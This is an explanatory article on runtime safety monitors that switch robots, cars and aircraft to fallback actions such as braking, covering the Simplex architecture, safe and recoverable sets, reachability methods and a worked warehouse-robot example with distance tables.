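# Runtime safety monitors that link predicted behaviour to fallback actions in cyber-physical systems

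## Background: controller, monitor and fallback action

A runtime safety monitor is a component that checks a machine while it runs. It predicts the range of the machine's behaviour over the next few moments and, when that range is no longer acceptable, triggers a prepared action such as slowing down or stopping. Engineers use these monitors in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical motion or processes through sensors and actuators. Examples include robots, cars, aircraft, power stations and hospital infusion pumps.

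A warehouse robot drives down an aisle at 2 metres per second while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, so the gap between them shrinks by 3.6 metres every second. A neural network steers the robot and sets its speed. The network has behaved well in trials, but nobody has fully verified it, which would mean showing that it meets its safety requirements in every situation that could arise. The network will most likely slow the robot down for the person, and the monitor is there in case it doesn't.

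### The parts and one control cycle

The network is the robot's main controller, the component that does the robot's job, here moving goods from one shelf to another. The robot also has sensors, such as a laser scanner and wheel-speed sensors, and actuators, its motors and brakes. The monitor sits between the main controller and the actuators, so every command must pass through it. The fallback action is the behaviour that takes over when the monitor intervenes. For this robot, it is a firm stop in a straight line.

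A neural network with a direct connection to the motors could bypass the monitor. To prevent this, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divide one computer into two isolated halves. The protected half handles sensing and actuation and runs the monitor and the fallback controller. The neural network runs in the other half, typically under Linux, and can only propose commands.

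A control cycle begins when sensors measure the robot's speed and the person's position. Software combines these readings into an estimate of the state, meaning where everything is and how fast it is moving. Crenshaw (2008) notes in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* that software cannot detect a collision directly. It has only the sensor readings, and if a sensor has failed, those readings can look normal while the vehicle is scraping along a wall.

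The monitor then predicts how the gap will change, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs time and distance to stop, and once the gap is too small it is too late to brake. It computes a predicted range, which is the interval in which the gap will lie over the next second or two if the network's proposed command goes ahead. The range allows for sensor error and for a person who speeds up or hesitates.

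The monitor then compares this interval with the ranges in its specification, which set how much distance the robot must keep. If the whole interval is acceptable, the network's command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor discards the command and the brakes receive the fallback command. At ten cycles per second, the gap would shrink by 36 centimetres between checks, so a correct command that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. Nesti and colleagues use the same switch to the fallback controller for both wrong commands and missed deadlines.

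In Crenshaw's account, both controllers calculate a command in every cycle, so a fallback command is always ready. The chosen command also goes back into the software's model of the machine, because the next prediction depends on what the machine is already doing.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, put this arrangement into compact notation. Let $x$ be the state, $u_{\text{des}}$ the command that the main controller wants, and $u_{\text{act}}$ the command that the actuators receive. Monitor and fallback together form a function

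$$u_{\text{act}} = f(x, u_{\text{des}})$$

with two aims in strict order. It must keep the state within the safety constraints, and as far as that permits it should keep $u_{\text{act}}$ close to $u_{\text{des}}$. Note what is missing from the brackets. The function takes no information about how the main controller arrived at its command, so a neural network, a hand-written program or a human driver could occupy that place and $f$ would stay the same.

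### Why engineers check during operation

Testing before deployment cannot establish that the network is safe enough to run without a monitor, because lighting, clothing, loads, floor conditions and the habits of the people in the warehouse combine in more ways than any test programme can cover. Civil aviation shows how much testing could be needed. Hobbs and colleagues cite its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about one failure in a billion flight hours (roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying).

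Learned controllers add further difficulties. Nesti and colleagues note that a neural network's output becomes unreliable when objects appear that were absent from its training data, and that an attacker can make the network give a wrong answer with very high confidence by altering an image too slightly for a human to notice. Graphics processors also shorten a network's average response time but make individual delays vary widely, and whether a braking command arrives in time depends on the worst-case delay.

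Mathematical proof is the other route. Researchers have proved useful properties of some neural-network controllers, but proof gets harder as the networks grow. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, see "severe scalability and specification challenges" in applying formal verification directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now build into vehicles and robots. Specification is as important a problem as scalability, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and it is hard to define mathematically what makes a patch of pixels a person. Zheng and colleagues want to concentrate formal reasoning on the parts where correctness has a clear definition, and they pair the learned controller with a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller.

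This makes safety easier to prove. Whether a robot of known mass can stop within a given distance on a known floor is a question of mechanics, and the answer does not depend on the network. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying safety becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. This is probably the main attraction for a company that retrains its network every few weeks.

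Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor adds components that can fail, evidence that a certifier will need to review, and openings for a cyber-attack. They advise against adding one where a simple controller could do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also do not regard a monitor as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. That seems right on practical grounds alone, since a robot with a poor main controller and a good monitor would brake most of the time.

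### Neighbouring techniques

Offline verification establishes, before the system runs, that a requirement holds in every state that the system's model allows. A monitor checks only whether the requirement holds from the robot's current state, so it can finish within a fraction of a second. Offline verification is still needed to check the monitor and the fallback action before anyone relies on them.

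An anomaly detector reports that an input is unlike earlier inputs. This is easily confused with monitoring for danger, but an unusual input is not necessarily dangerous. A detector might flag someone in a carnival costume walking away at the far end of the hall, who poses no threat, and miss a worker in standard overalls who is walking towards the robot and could be injured. It can still be useful as one signal among others. Nesti and colleagues name out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs unlike the training data, as a possible addition to a monitor, but they did not include it in their own experiments.

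An emergency button may trigger the same stop as the monitor, but only after a person notices the danger and reaches for the button. In the warehouse aisle, one second of hesitation adds 3.6 metres of travel before the stop.

The main controller can be a human who becomes unable to act, as in a May 2016 incident that Hobbs and colleagues recount. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit gave warnings, and the instructor, watching from a second aircraft, told the student three times by radio to end the dive, but the student could not hear them. At about the moment of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a monitor that the Air Force had introduced less than two years before, rolled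 the wings level and pulled the nose up. It brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Origin in the Simplex architecture

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They wanted to change a plant's software without shutting the plant down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The improvement never reached production because the technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to modify that code had taken the whole process down, and the line manager did not want to try again.

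The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and use the majority's output, which guards against a broken computer but not against a bug that all the copies share. It also led to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the old majority outvotes them, but if engineers upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

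Simplex avoids this by requiring redundant controllers only to meet the same requirements, not to produce the same output. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin, for example, work differently but both keep an airline passenger breathing. An old, trusted controller can therefore back up a new, untested one and take over when needed.

To show that this worked, Sha and colleagues used an inverted pendulum, a rod that a small cart keeps upright by moving back and forth. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. By their account, the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. The demonstration is striking, but it used one small machine whose physics engineers know extremely well. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) later applied the architecture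 to vapour deposition, an industrial process that chip makers use to lay down thin films.

The general principle got its name from an article in the magazine *IEEE Software*. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when several teams build it in different ways. Lecture slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the reasoning as three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, some bugs are harder to remove than others, and all budgets are finite. A simple formula that satisfies them is

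$$R(t) = e^{-kCt/E}$$

where $R(t)$ is the probability that a program runs for a time $t$ without failing, $C$ is its complexity, $E$ is the effort that went into developing it, and $k$ is a constant. Suppose that a team splits its budget equally among three versions of a complex controller. Each version gets $E/3$, so the failure rate $kC/E$ of each one triples, and a majority vote has to make up for that before it gains anything. If the team spends the whole budget on one component with a tenth of the complexity, the failure rate falls to a tenth. The formula is a toy and nobody should read a real failure rate off it. It does explain why Simplex puts its trust in one small component.

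*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of two sorting programs, a slow one that is provably correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or alter any. A quick pass through the result shows whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking a sorted list is far easier than sorting one.

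Physical machines rarely allow such a clear check. For example, nobody can say whether a single steering command is "correct". Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which accepts a command if the simple controller could still handle the state that follows. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

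### Names, and the questions that remain

Engineers in different fields have reinvented this arrangement many times, so it has several names. Hobbs and colleagues use "run time assurance", which other writers spell "runtime assurance", and "safety filter", which suits designs that adjust a command slightly instead of replacing it. "Shield" is the usual word in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and the shield blocks dangerous trials. "Safety cage" names a closely related design. The main controller is also called the advanced, nominal or unverified controller, and the component that carries out the fallback action is also called the backup, recovery or safety controller.

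Whichever of these names they use, designers have to answer the same questions before anyone should walk in front of the robot. They have to define what counts as safe, because a robot that is touching nobody may still be unable to stop in time. They also need to establish what the monitor predicts, how often the prediction is right, what the fallback action does, and whether that action is itself safe. Stopping in place, for example, is an option for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

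Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" A second monitor could check the first, and a third the second, but the series would never end. Simplex designers prefer to avoid this by making the monitor and fallback simple enough to verify directly. This verification covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Crenshaw notes that Simplex could not have kept the pendulum in its well-known demonstration upright if a sensor had been faulty, even if no audience member had altered the software.

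## Which states are safe

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. It will reach the wall in 14 milliseconds, and to stop within two feet it would have to decelerate at more than 160 times the acceleration of gravity. A monitor that checked only for contact would treat this state as safe.

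### Allowed, safe and recoverable states

The allowed set contains the states that break no safety requirement at this moment. Engineers write each requirement as a function $\varphi_i$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the requirement holds, so that

$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}$$

For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, $\varphi$ is their separation minus 30. The pair's state has eight numbers, the position and velocity of each aircraft in two dimensions, but $\varphi$ uses only the four for position. The aircraft can therefore be just over 30 metres apart, and so in the allowed set, while closing too fast for the second one to turn away.

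The safe set leaves such states out. It contains the allowed states from which some available control can keep the system allowed for ever. To make this exact, control theorists use the notion of forward invariance. A set $S$ is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it:

$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller as well as the machine. A set of positions and speeds can be forward invariant for a robot that brakes near the racks, but not for the same robot with its motors stuck at full power. A set is control invariant if at least one controller, within the limits of the motors and brakes, makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant part of the allowed set is called the viability kernel, and it is the largest safe set the machine can achieve. Hobbs and colleagues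 also call smaller forward invariant sets "safe sets", and these are easier to find.

The car at the wall is in the allowed set but outside the viability kernel. Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) defines it as a state that must lead to a collision within a certain time once the robot has entered it.

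It is little help to know that some control would save the robot if nobody can find that control in a tenth of a second. What matters in practice is whether the prepared fallback action would work from here. The recoverable set contains the states from which it would. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define it for a fallback $\pi$, a time horizon $T$ and a set $S_0$ of safe end states. In slightly simplified notation,

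$$R^{\pi}(T; S_0) = \{x_0 \in C_A : x(t) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \in [0,T], \text{ and } x(T) \in S_0\}$$

where $x(t)$ is the path that the system follows from $x_0$ under the fallback. The path must stay allowed all the way, and it must end somewhere the fallback can hold the system indefinitely, such as at a standstill. Every recoverable state is therefore in the viability kernel, and every state in the viability kernel is allowed. The reverse fails at both steps.

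### Braking towards a fixed obstacle

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight at a rack with nobody nearby. It is a distance $d$ from the rack and moving at speed $v$. Its firm stop begins after a reaction time $t$ and then slows the robot at a constant rate $b$.

During the reaction time the robot keeps its speed and covers $vt$. Braking then takes a time $v/b$, and since the speed falls evenly from $v$ to zero, the average speed is $v/2$. The braking distance is the product of the two, $v^2/(2b)$. The robot stops in time if

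$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

and the states $(d, v)$ that satisfy this inequality are the recoverable set.

Take a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, which allows for one monitoring cycle of a tenth of a second and as much again for the brakes to respond. Let the robot slow at 2 m/s² on a dry floor and at 1 m/s² on a wet one. These are the distances it needs:

| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
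| 1 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.40 m | 2.40 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.85 m | 5.10 m |

Water on the floor shrinks the recoverable set but not the allowed set, since the rack has not moved. At 1.4 metres from the rack, the robot may travel at 2 m/s on a dry floor but only at about 1.5 m/s on a wet one. If the monitor works as designed but still uses the dry-floor value of $b$, it will let the robot reach that point at 2 m/s, and the robot will hit the rack at 1.4 m/s with its brakes working and fully on.

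The recoverable set also depends on the horizon $T$. A robot moving at 2 m/s on a dry floor takes 1.2 seconds to stop, including the reaction time. With a one-second horizon, this state fails the test even in an empty hall, because the robot is still moving when the second is up. Kim and colleagues note that a longer horizon enlarges the recoverable set, and that with $T = 0$ only the end states remain.

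### A better fallback gives the main controller more room

When a machine moves in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle, no action is better at avoiding a collision than full braking. The recoverable set for braking is therefore the whole viability kernel, provided that the model of the machine includes its reaction time. The two sets are no longer equal if the machine can also go around the obstacle.

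Chen et al. (2023), in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios*, simulated a car travelling at 25 m/s behind another travelling at 16.7 m/s. The lead car suddenly braked at 7 m/s². Emergency braking could no longer prevent a collision, but the following car avoided one by steering round the lead car. A monitor whose only fallback was braking would have had to intervene earlier.

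By a rough calculation, a car needs less distance to swerve around an obstacle than to stop at high speed, but more at low speed. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed $v$. Moving sideways by a distance $w$ at a lateral acceleration $a$ takes a time $\sqrt{2w/a}$ at any speed, so the distance covered in that time, $v\sqrt{2w/a}$, grows only in proportion to the speed. If a car has to move 2 metres sideways to pass a stationary obstacle, with $a$ = 5 m/s² and a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², then at 25 m/s it needs 22 metres to swerve and 39 to stop. At 5 m/s it needs 4.5 metres to swerve and 1.6 to stop. The two distances are equal at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

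This treats the car as a point that can accelerate sideways at once, which makes steering look more effective than it is. Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, compared four vehicle models and found that the three simpler ones, including the point model, give the wrong latest moment for steering in some conditions. In tests at 65 km/h, *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) found that the steering system lagged, so the car moved sideways sooner when it braked its wheels individually than when it only steered. Even so, the last successful swerve round a crossing pedestrian in that work began 0.42 seconds before the predicted impact. With that little time left, a car that can only brake, even at 9 m/s², avoids the pedestrian only if it is travelling below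 about 27 km/h.

A monitor that can fall back on either braking or steering can accept any state from which at least one of them works. Kovaceva and colleagues check first whether braking would avoid the collision and, if not, whether steering would. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a path-following robot. It uses several verified fallback controllers instead of one, so that the unverified main controller can work in a larger region.

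However, engineers have to verify every added fallback, and a swerve needs empty floor beside the robot, which a warehouse aisle may not have. Kim and colleagues warn that a poor or overly aggressive fallback shrinks the recoverable set, so the main controller can no longer operate in some states that were never dangerous.

### How engineers compute these sets

For a robot on a straight line, one inequality describes the recoverable set. Most machines have more variables and more complicated physics, so engineers choose between several methods of finding the set.

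**Hamilton–Jacobi reachability** aims at the whole viability kernel. It treats control as a game in which one player picks the commands and the other picks the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or another vehicle's steering, with the aim of causing a failure. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far the state is from failure, with zero or less meaning that failure has occurred. The calculation starts at the last time step, $K$, where the value $V(x,K)$ is simply $\ell(x)$, and works backwards:

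$$V(x,k) = \min\Big(\ell(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d),\,k+1\big)\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the command, $d$ now stands for the disturbance, and $f$ gives the next state. $V$ is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it always chooses the best command and the disturbance is always the worst possible. A state with $V \le 0$ is lost. For the robot, the only lost states at the last step are those in which it is touching the rack. One step earlier, the lost states also include those so close and fast that even full braking ends in contact. The set of lost states grows with each step back until further steps add no new ones.

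The result holds for the worst case, provided that the model is right and the real disturbances stay within the assumed limits. However, a computer normally solves the equation on a grid, which grows rapidly as variables are added. With 51 points per variable, the grid has 2,601 cells for two variables, 6.8 million for four, and 17.6 billion for six. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a six-variable calculation for a model car that took over 115 hours and filled 2.4 gigabytes. The grid was still so coarse that the controller using it crashed the car before the end of a three-lap trial.

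Faster hardware has helped with small models. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable but 220 milliseconds with 51 points, which is too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. They describe a "4D ceiling" and note that the exponential growth remains. Within that limit, a robot could recompute its safe set as conditions change, for example from the current friction of the floor, which would deal with the puddle. They propose this use but have not yet compared such a robot with one that relies on a stored set.

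Neural networks can approximate $V$ without a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) handle test problems with up to 80 variables. In one with 13 variables, a drone has to fly through a gate. The network marked as safe 0.14% of the starting states from which the drone failed, and rejected about a fifth of those from which it succeeded. They could also certify most of the predicted safe set, but only in the statistical sense that, with very high confidence, at most 1% of the certified states lead to a violation. This is impressive for a problem with 13 variables, but much weaker than a guarantee that no certified state leads to a violation.

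Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, limits the effect of a network's errors. In these problems, $V$ is never larger than the robot's present distance to the nearest obstacle, so Derajić computes that distance directly and trains the network to learn only how much to subtract for the robot's speed, heading and limited braking. Because the subtracted amount can't be negative, the predicted safe set never overlaps a detected obstacle, however wrong the network is. The set can still include states from which the robot can't stop in time.

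**A Lyapunov region of attraction** is a recoverable set for one fallback controller. The engineer looks for a function $V(x)$, different from the one above, that, like stored energy, is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback is in control. If the system starts with $V(x) \le c$, then $V(x)$ stays at or below $c$. If all the states with $V(x) \le c$ are allowed, they form a safe set.

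Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. The allowed set is a square, and they use

$$V(x) = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$$

where $x_1$ is the position and $x_2$ the speed. The states with $V(x) \le 1$ form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the square. Some of the states outside it are also safe, but this function cannot show it. The check during operation costs almost nothing, since it only has to evaluate one short formula.

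Finding a suitable function is the hard part. Software can search for one if the equations of motion are polynomials, but the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation. Jäger and colleagues add that a single function for all operating conditions must allow for the worst of them, and that ellipses fit lopsided regions badly. They use a method related to Lyapunov's to certify a small core region. To enlarge the region before the robot goes into service, they then calculate which other states the fallback will bring into that core.

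**Barrier functions** describe a safe set by a function $h$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. To keep the system in the set, it is enough that $h$ doesn't fall when it is at zero. A rule that applied only on the boundary would act very late, so engineers normally use a condition that holds throughout the set:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate of change of $h$ under the command $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero.

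If the reaction time is ignored, a suitable function for the braking robot is $h = 2bd - v^2$, where $d$ is again the distance to the rack. If $a$ is the commanded acceleration, then $\dot{h} = -2v(b + a)$. The following values assume the dry floor, a speed of 2 m/s and $\alpha(h) = h$. At 3 metres from the rack, $h$ is 8 and the condition becomes $a \le 0$, so the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At 2 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 metre, where $h$ is zero, it must brake fully. Some monitors use this inequality to adjust the main controller's commands.

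Choosing $h = d$, the distance itself, fails because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the command. If the distance reaches zero while the robot is still moving, no command can satisfy the condition. The condition needs a control invariant set, and $h = d$ describes only the allowed set. Barrier functions are a convenient way to write down a safe set, but someone still has to find that set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the key challenge of the method.

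**Simulating the fallback** lets a monitor check the system's current state without describing the full set of safe states. The monitor simulates the fallback from that state and checks whether the path stays within allowed states and ends in a known safe one. The result applies only to the current state, which is all the monitor needs. The computation grows with the length of the simulation rather than rising steeply with the number of variables, and an engineer can account for a wet floor by changing one parameter. For complex machines, this is often the only practical method.

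The answer depends on how accurate the simulation is. Hobbs and colleagues note that small errors matter more the longer the simulated path, so it helps to have a large set of known safe end states that the path can reach early. The computer also checks the path only at intervals. At ten checks per simulated second, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 centimetres between checks, so they could miss a narrow post. Shorter intervals or a safety margin around the obstacles deal with this.

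### People who move as they like

A rack stays where it is, but a person may walk towards the robot, turn round, or step into its path for fun. If the requirement is no contact with people, the safe set is empty, because a person can always walk up to a parked robot and touch it.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore change the requirement. They observe that other moving agents "might actively try to ruin safety", and ask instead that no collision should happen for which the robot is to blame. Under what they call passive safety, contact counts as a violation only if the robot is moving. A standstill then becomes a safe end state again, and the braking formula needs only one more term. If people move at no more than $V$, a person can cover $V(t + v/b)$ while the robot reacts and brakes, so

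$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right)$$

With the person walking at 1.6 m/s and the robot driving at 2 m/s, the required gap is 3.3 metres on the dry floor and 5.9 metres on the wet one. *SafeGuardPF* (2016) uses a stricter requirement that also accounts for the robot speeding up during its reaction time. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove passive safety for robots and obstacles moving in a plane, and the proof holds for any speeds, braking rate and reaction time.

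Choosing $V$ requires a judgement about the people in the warehouse, because the mathematics does not determine it. A guarantee that assumes people move at up to 1.6 m/s does not cover someone running at 4 m/s. A robot that allows for runners needs 6.2 metres on a dry floor and will stop far more often.

Passive safety also allows a robot to stop directly in front of a loaded forklift that can't brake in time. Mitsch and colleagues define passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. A forklift travelling at 3 m/s needs 6 metres to stop if its driver takes a second to react and it brakes at 1.5 m/s². If the driver reacts only after the robot has come to rest, the required gap on a dry floor is 11 metres. Calculating this gap requires estimates of the forklift's braking and the driver's reaction time, and an error in either can make the gap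 too small.

### When every action harms someone

These definitions give no guidance outside the viability kernel, where a violation is unavoidable. They don't distinguish a collision at walking pace from one at full speed. Hobbs and colleagues remark that once a system has left its safe set, steering it back towards that set is not necessarily the best response.

Emergency systems in cars follow an order of preference. In one algorithm in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019), the car steers if braking can't prevent the crash, and if steering can't prevent it either, the car brakes to reduce the impact speed as far as possible. Braking is worthwhile even when it can't prevent the crash. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake at 9 m/s² when it is 8 metres from a pedestrian hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h, with a quarter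 of its original kinetic energy.

The rule works because braking harms nobody else. If the only way to avoid hitting one person is to swerve into another, the engineer has to decide beforehand how to compare the two injuries, because calculating safe sets does not determine this.

If a monitor keeps the robot in the recoverable set, this choice should never arise as long as the monitor's assumptions hold. Those assumptions fail most easily when somebody steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead. To allow for that, the warehouse robot would have to pass every blind corner at about 17 centimetres per second, even on a dry floor. Few warehouses would accept that speed, so designers either assume that nobody will step out there or put up a barrier to prevent it.

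## Specifying the monitor: requirements, ranges and events

The warehouse robot's monitor makes a decision ten times a second, so its rules must be unambiguous. Engineers start from an injury they want to prevent and state a requirement in words. They then turn this into a formula, and the formula into a short table that gives an action for every distance between the robot and a person.

### From a hazard to a requirement

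A hazard analysis lists the ways a machine could hurt someone and looks for the causes of each. For example, the warehouse robot could hit a person while moving because the neural network brakes too late or not at all, the laser scanner misses the person, or a long box sticks out in front of the point from which the scanner measures.

The analysis also has to consider misuse of the machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), whose second part, ISO 10218-2, covers industrial robot installations, includes misuse that the installer can reasonably foresee. In a warehouse, a worker might hang a jacket over the scanner or ride on the robot.

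The monitor can't deal with all of these causes. Protruding boxes need a loading rule, and a covered scanner needs a self-test. The engineers write the requirement "always keep at least 0.3 m from any person" to guard against a network that brakes too late. The distance is a judgement, since it has to be large enough to allow for a swinging arm or a stumble but small enough to let the robot use narrow aisles.

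### The requirement in signal temporal logic

The English sentence doesn't settle how far ahead the monitor has to look. Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, makes this explicit:

$$\varphi = \square_{[0,\,1.2]}\,(d \ge 0.3)$$

Here $d$ is the gap in metres, the box means "always", and the subscript gives the time window in seconds. The window is 1.2 seconds because the robot takes that long to stop from 2 m/s. A person walking up to the robot after it has stopped does not violate the formula, which matches the passive safety of Mitsch and colleagues. The notation also has operators for "eventually" ($\lozenge$), which requires a condition to hold at least once in the window, and for "until".

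A trajectory either satisfies such a formula or breaks it, but a monitor also needs to know by how much. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give the standard rules for computing this number, the robustness value. For the condition $d \ge 0.3$ it is simply $d - 0.3$. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the smallest value in the window, and "eventually" the largest. The requirement for the robot therefore has the robustness value

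$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 1.2}\,\big(d(t) - 0.3\big)$$

Suppose that the robot starts its firm stop when the person is 4 metres away, and that the person keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The gap at five moments is:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 4.00 | 2.93 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| Gap minus 0.3 (m) | 3.70 | 2.63 | 1.70 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The smallest number in the bottom row is 0.38, so the robot meets the requirement with 38 centimetres to spare. If the person had started half a metre closer, the robustness value would have been −0.12. The robot would still have stopped 18 centimetres short of the person, but it would have broken the requirement.

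Lin and colleagues used a simulated cart that balances a pole to test how well this number reflects danger. The pole had to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass to produce motions unlike those in the neural network controller's training data. In many settings, the trajectories' similarity to the training data fell sharply but the robustness value stayed high, because the controller still kept the pole and cart within their limits.

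The cart example also shows that a robustness value can mix quantities with different units. The cart's value is the smaller of two margins: 12 minus the angle, in degrees, and 2.4 minus the position, in units of length. The position margin is never more than 2.4, so the angle has no effect on the value until the pole is within 2.4 degrees of its limit. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each margin by its limit. The warehouse requirement doesn't have this problem because it contains only one quantity.

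### How much room each action needs

The monitor can trigger either of two fallback actions, a firm stop or a slowdown to 0.5 m/s. The slowdown is less disruptive and gives the person time to step aside. For both actions, the engineers use the dry-floor values of 0.2 seconds for reaction time and 2 m/s² for braking, and assume that the person keeps walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s.

Before the robot comes to rest from 2 m/s, it travels 1.40 metres and the person walks 1.92 metres. With the margin of 0.3 metres, the stop needs a gap of

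$$1.40 + 1.92 + 0.30 = 3.62 \text{ m}$$

The slowdown takes more steps to work out because the person may keep approaching after the robot has slowed, and the robot must then still be able to stop.

| Phase | Duration (s) | Robot (m) | Person (m) | Gap shrinks by (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction at 2 m/s | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Braking from 2 to 0.5 m/s | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.20 | 2.14 |
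| Reaction at 0.5 m/s | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Braking from 0.5 m/s to rest | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 3.74 |

Adding the margin gives 4.04 metres, so the milder action needs 0.42 metres more than the direct stop. The two braking phases together are the same as in the direct stop, and the whole difference comes from the second reaction time. The monitor commands the later stop separately, and while the brakes respond, the robot keeps rolling and the person keeps walking.

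The monitor also has to allow for the time between checks. The reaction time of 0.2 seconds starts when the scanner takes a measurement and covers the computation and the response of the brakes, but not the wait for the next measurement. During that wait, the gap can shrink by another 0.36 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 4.04 + 0.36 = 4.40 metres for the robot to continue now and still be able to slow down at the next check.

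### Ranges, events and actions

These distances give the monitor's table for a robot that is driving at 2 m/s:

| Gap, lower end of the range | Event | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 4.40 m or more | none | pass on the network's command |
| 4.04 m to under 4.40 m | person approaching | slow to 0.5 m/s |
| under 4.04 m | person close | stop |

If a person walks up steadily from a distance, the monitor orders the slowdown first, because a gap of at least 4.40 metres at one check is still at least 4.04 metres at the next. The stop is for people who come round a corner or move faster than 1.6 m/s, and for missed checks. Below 3.62 metres, even the stop can't preserve the full margin, but it is still the best action available. A designer might give that range its own event, with the same action and a log entry, so that somebody finds out the guarantee no longer held.

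The table uses a range because the scanner has measurement errors. If the scanner measures 4.40 metres and may be wrong by 15 centimetres either way, the true gap lies between 4.25 and 4.55 metres. Using the middle of this range would let the robot continue. But if the true gap is 4.25 metres, it could shrink to 3.89 metres by the next check, which is too short for the slowdown, and the robot would have to brake to a halt. Using the lower end puts the robot in the "person approaching" row straight away.

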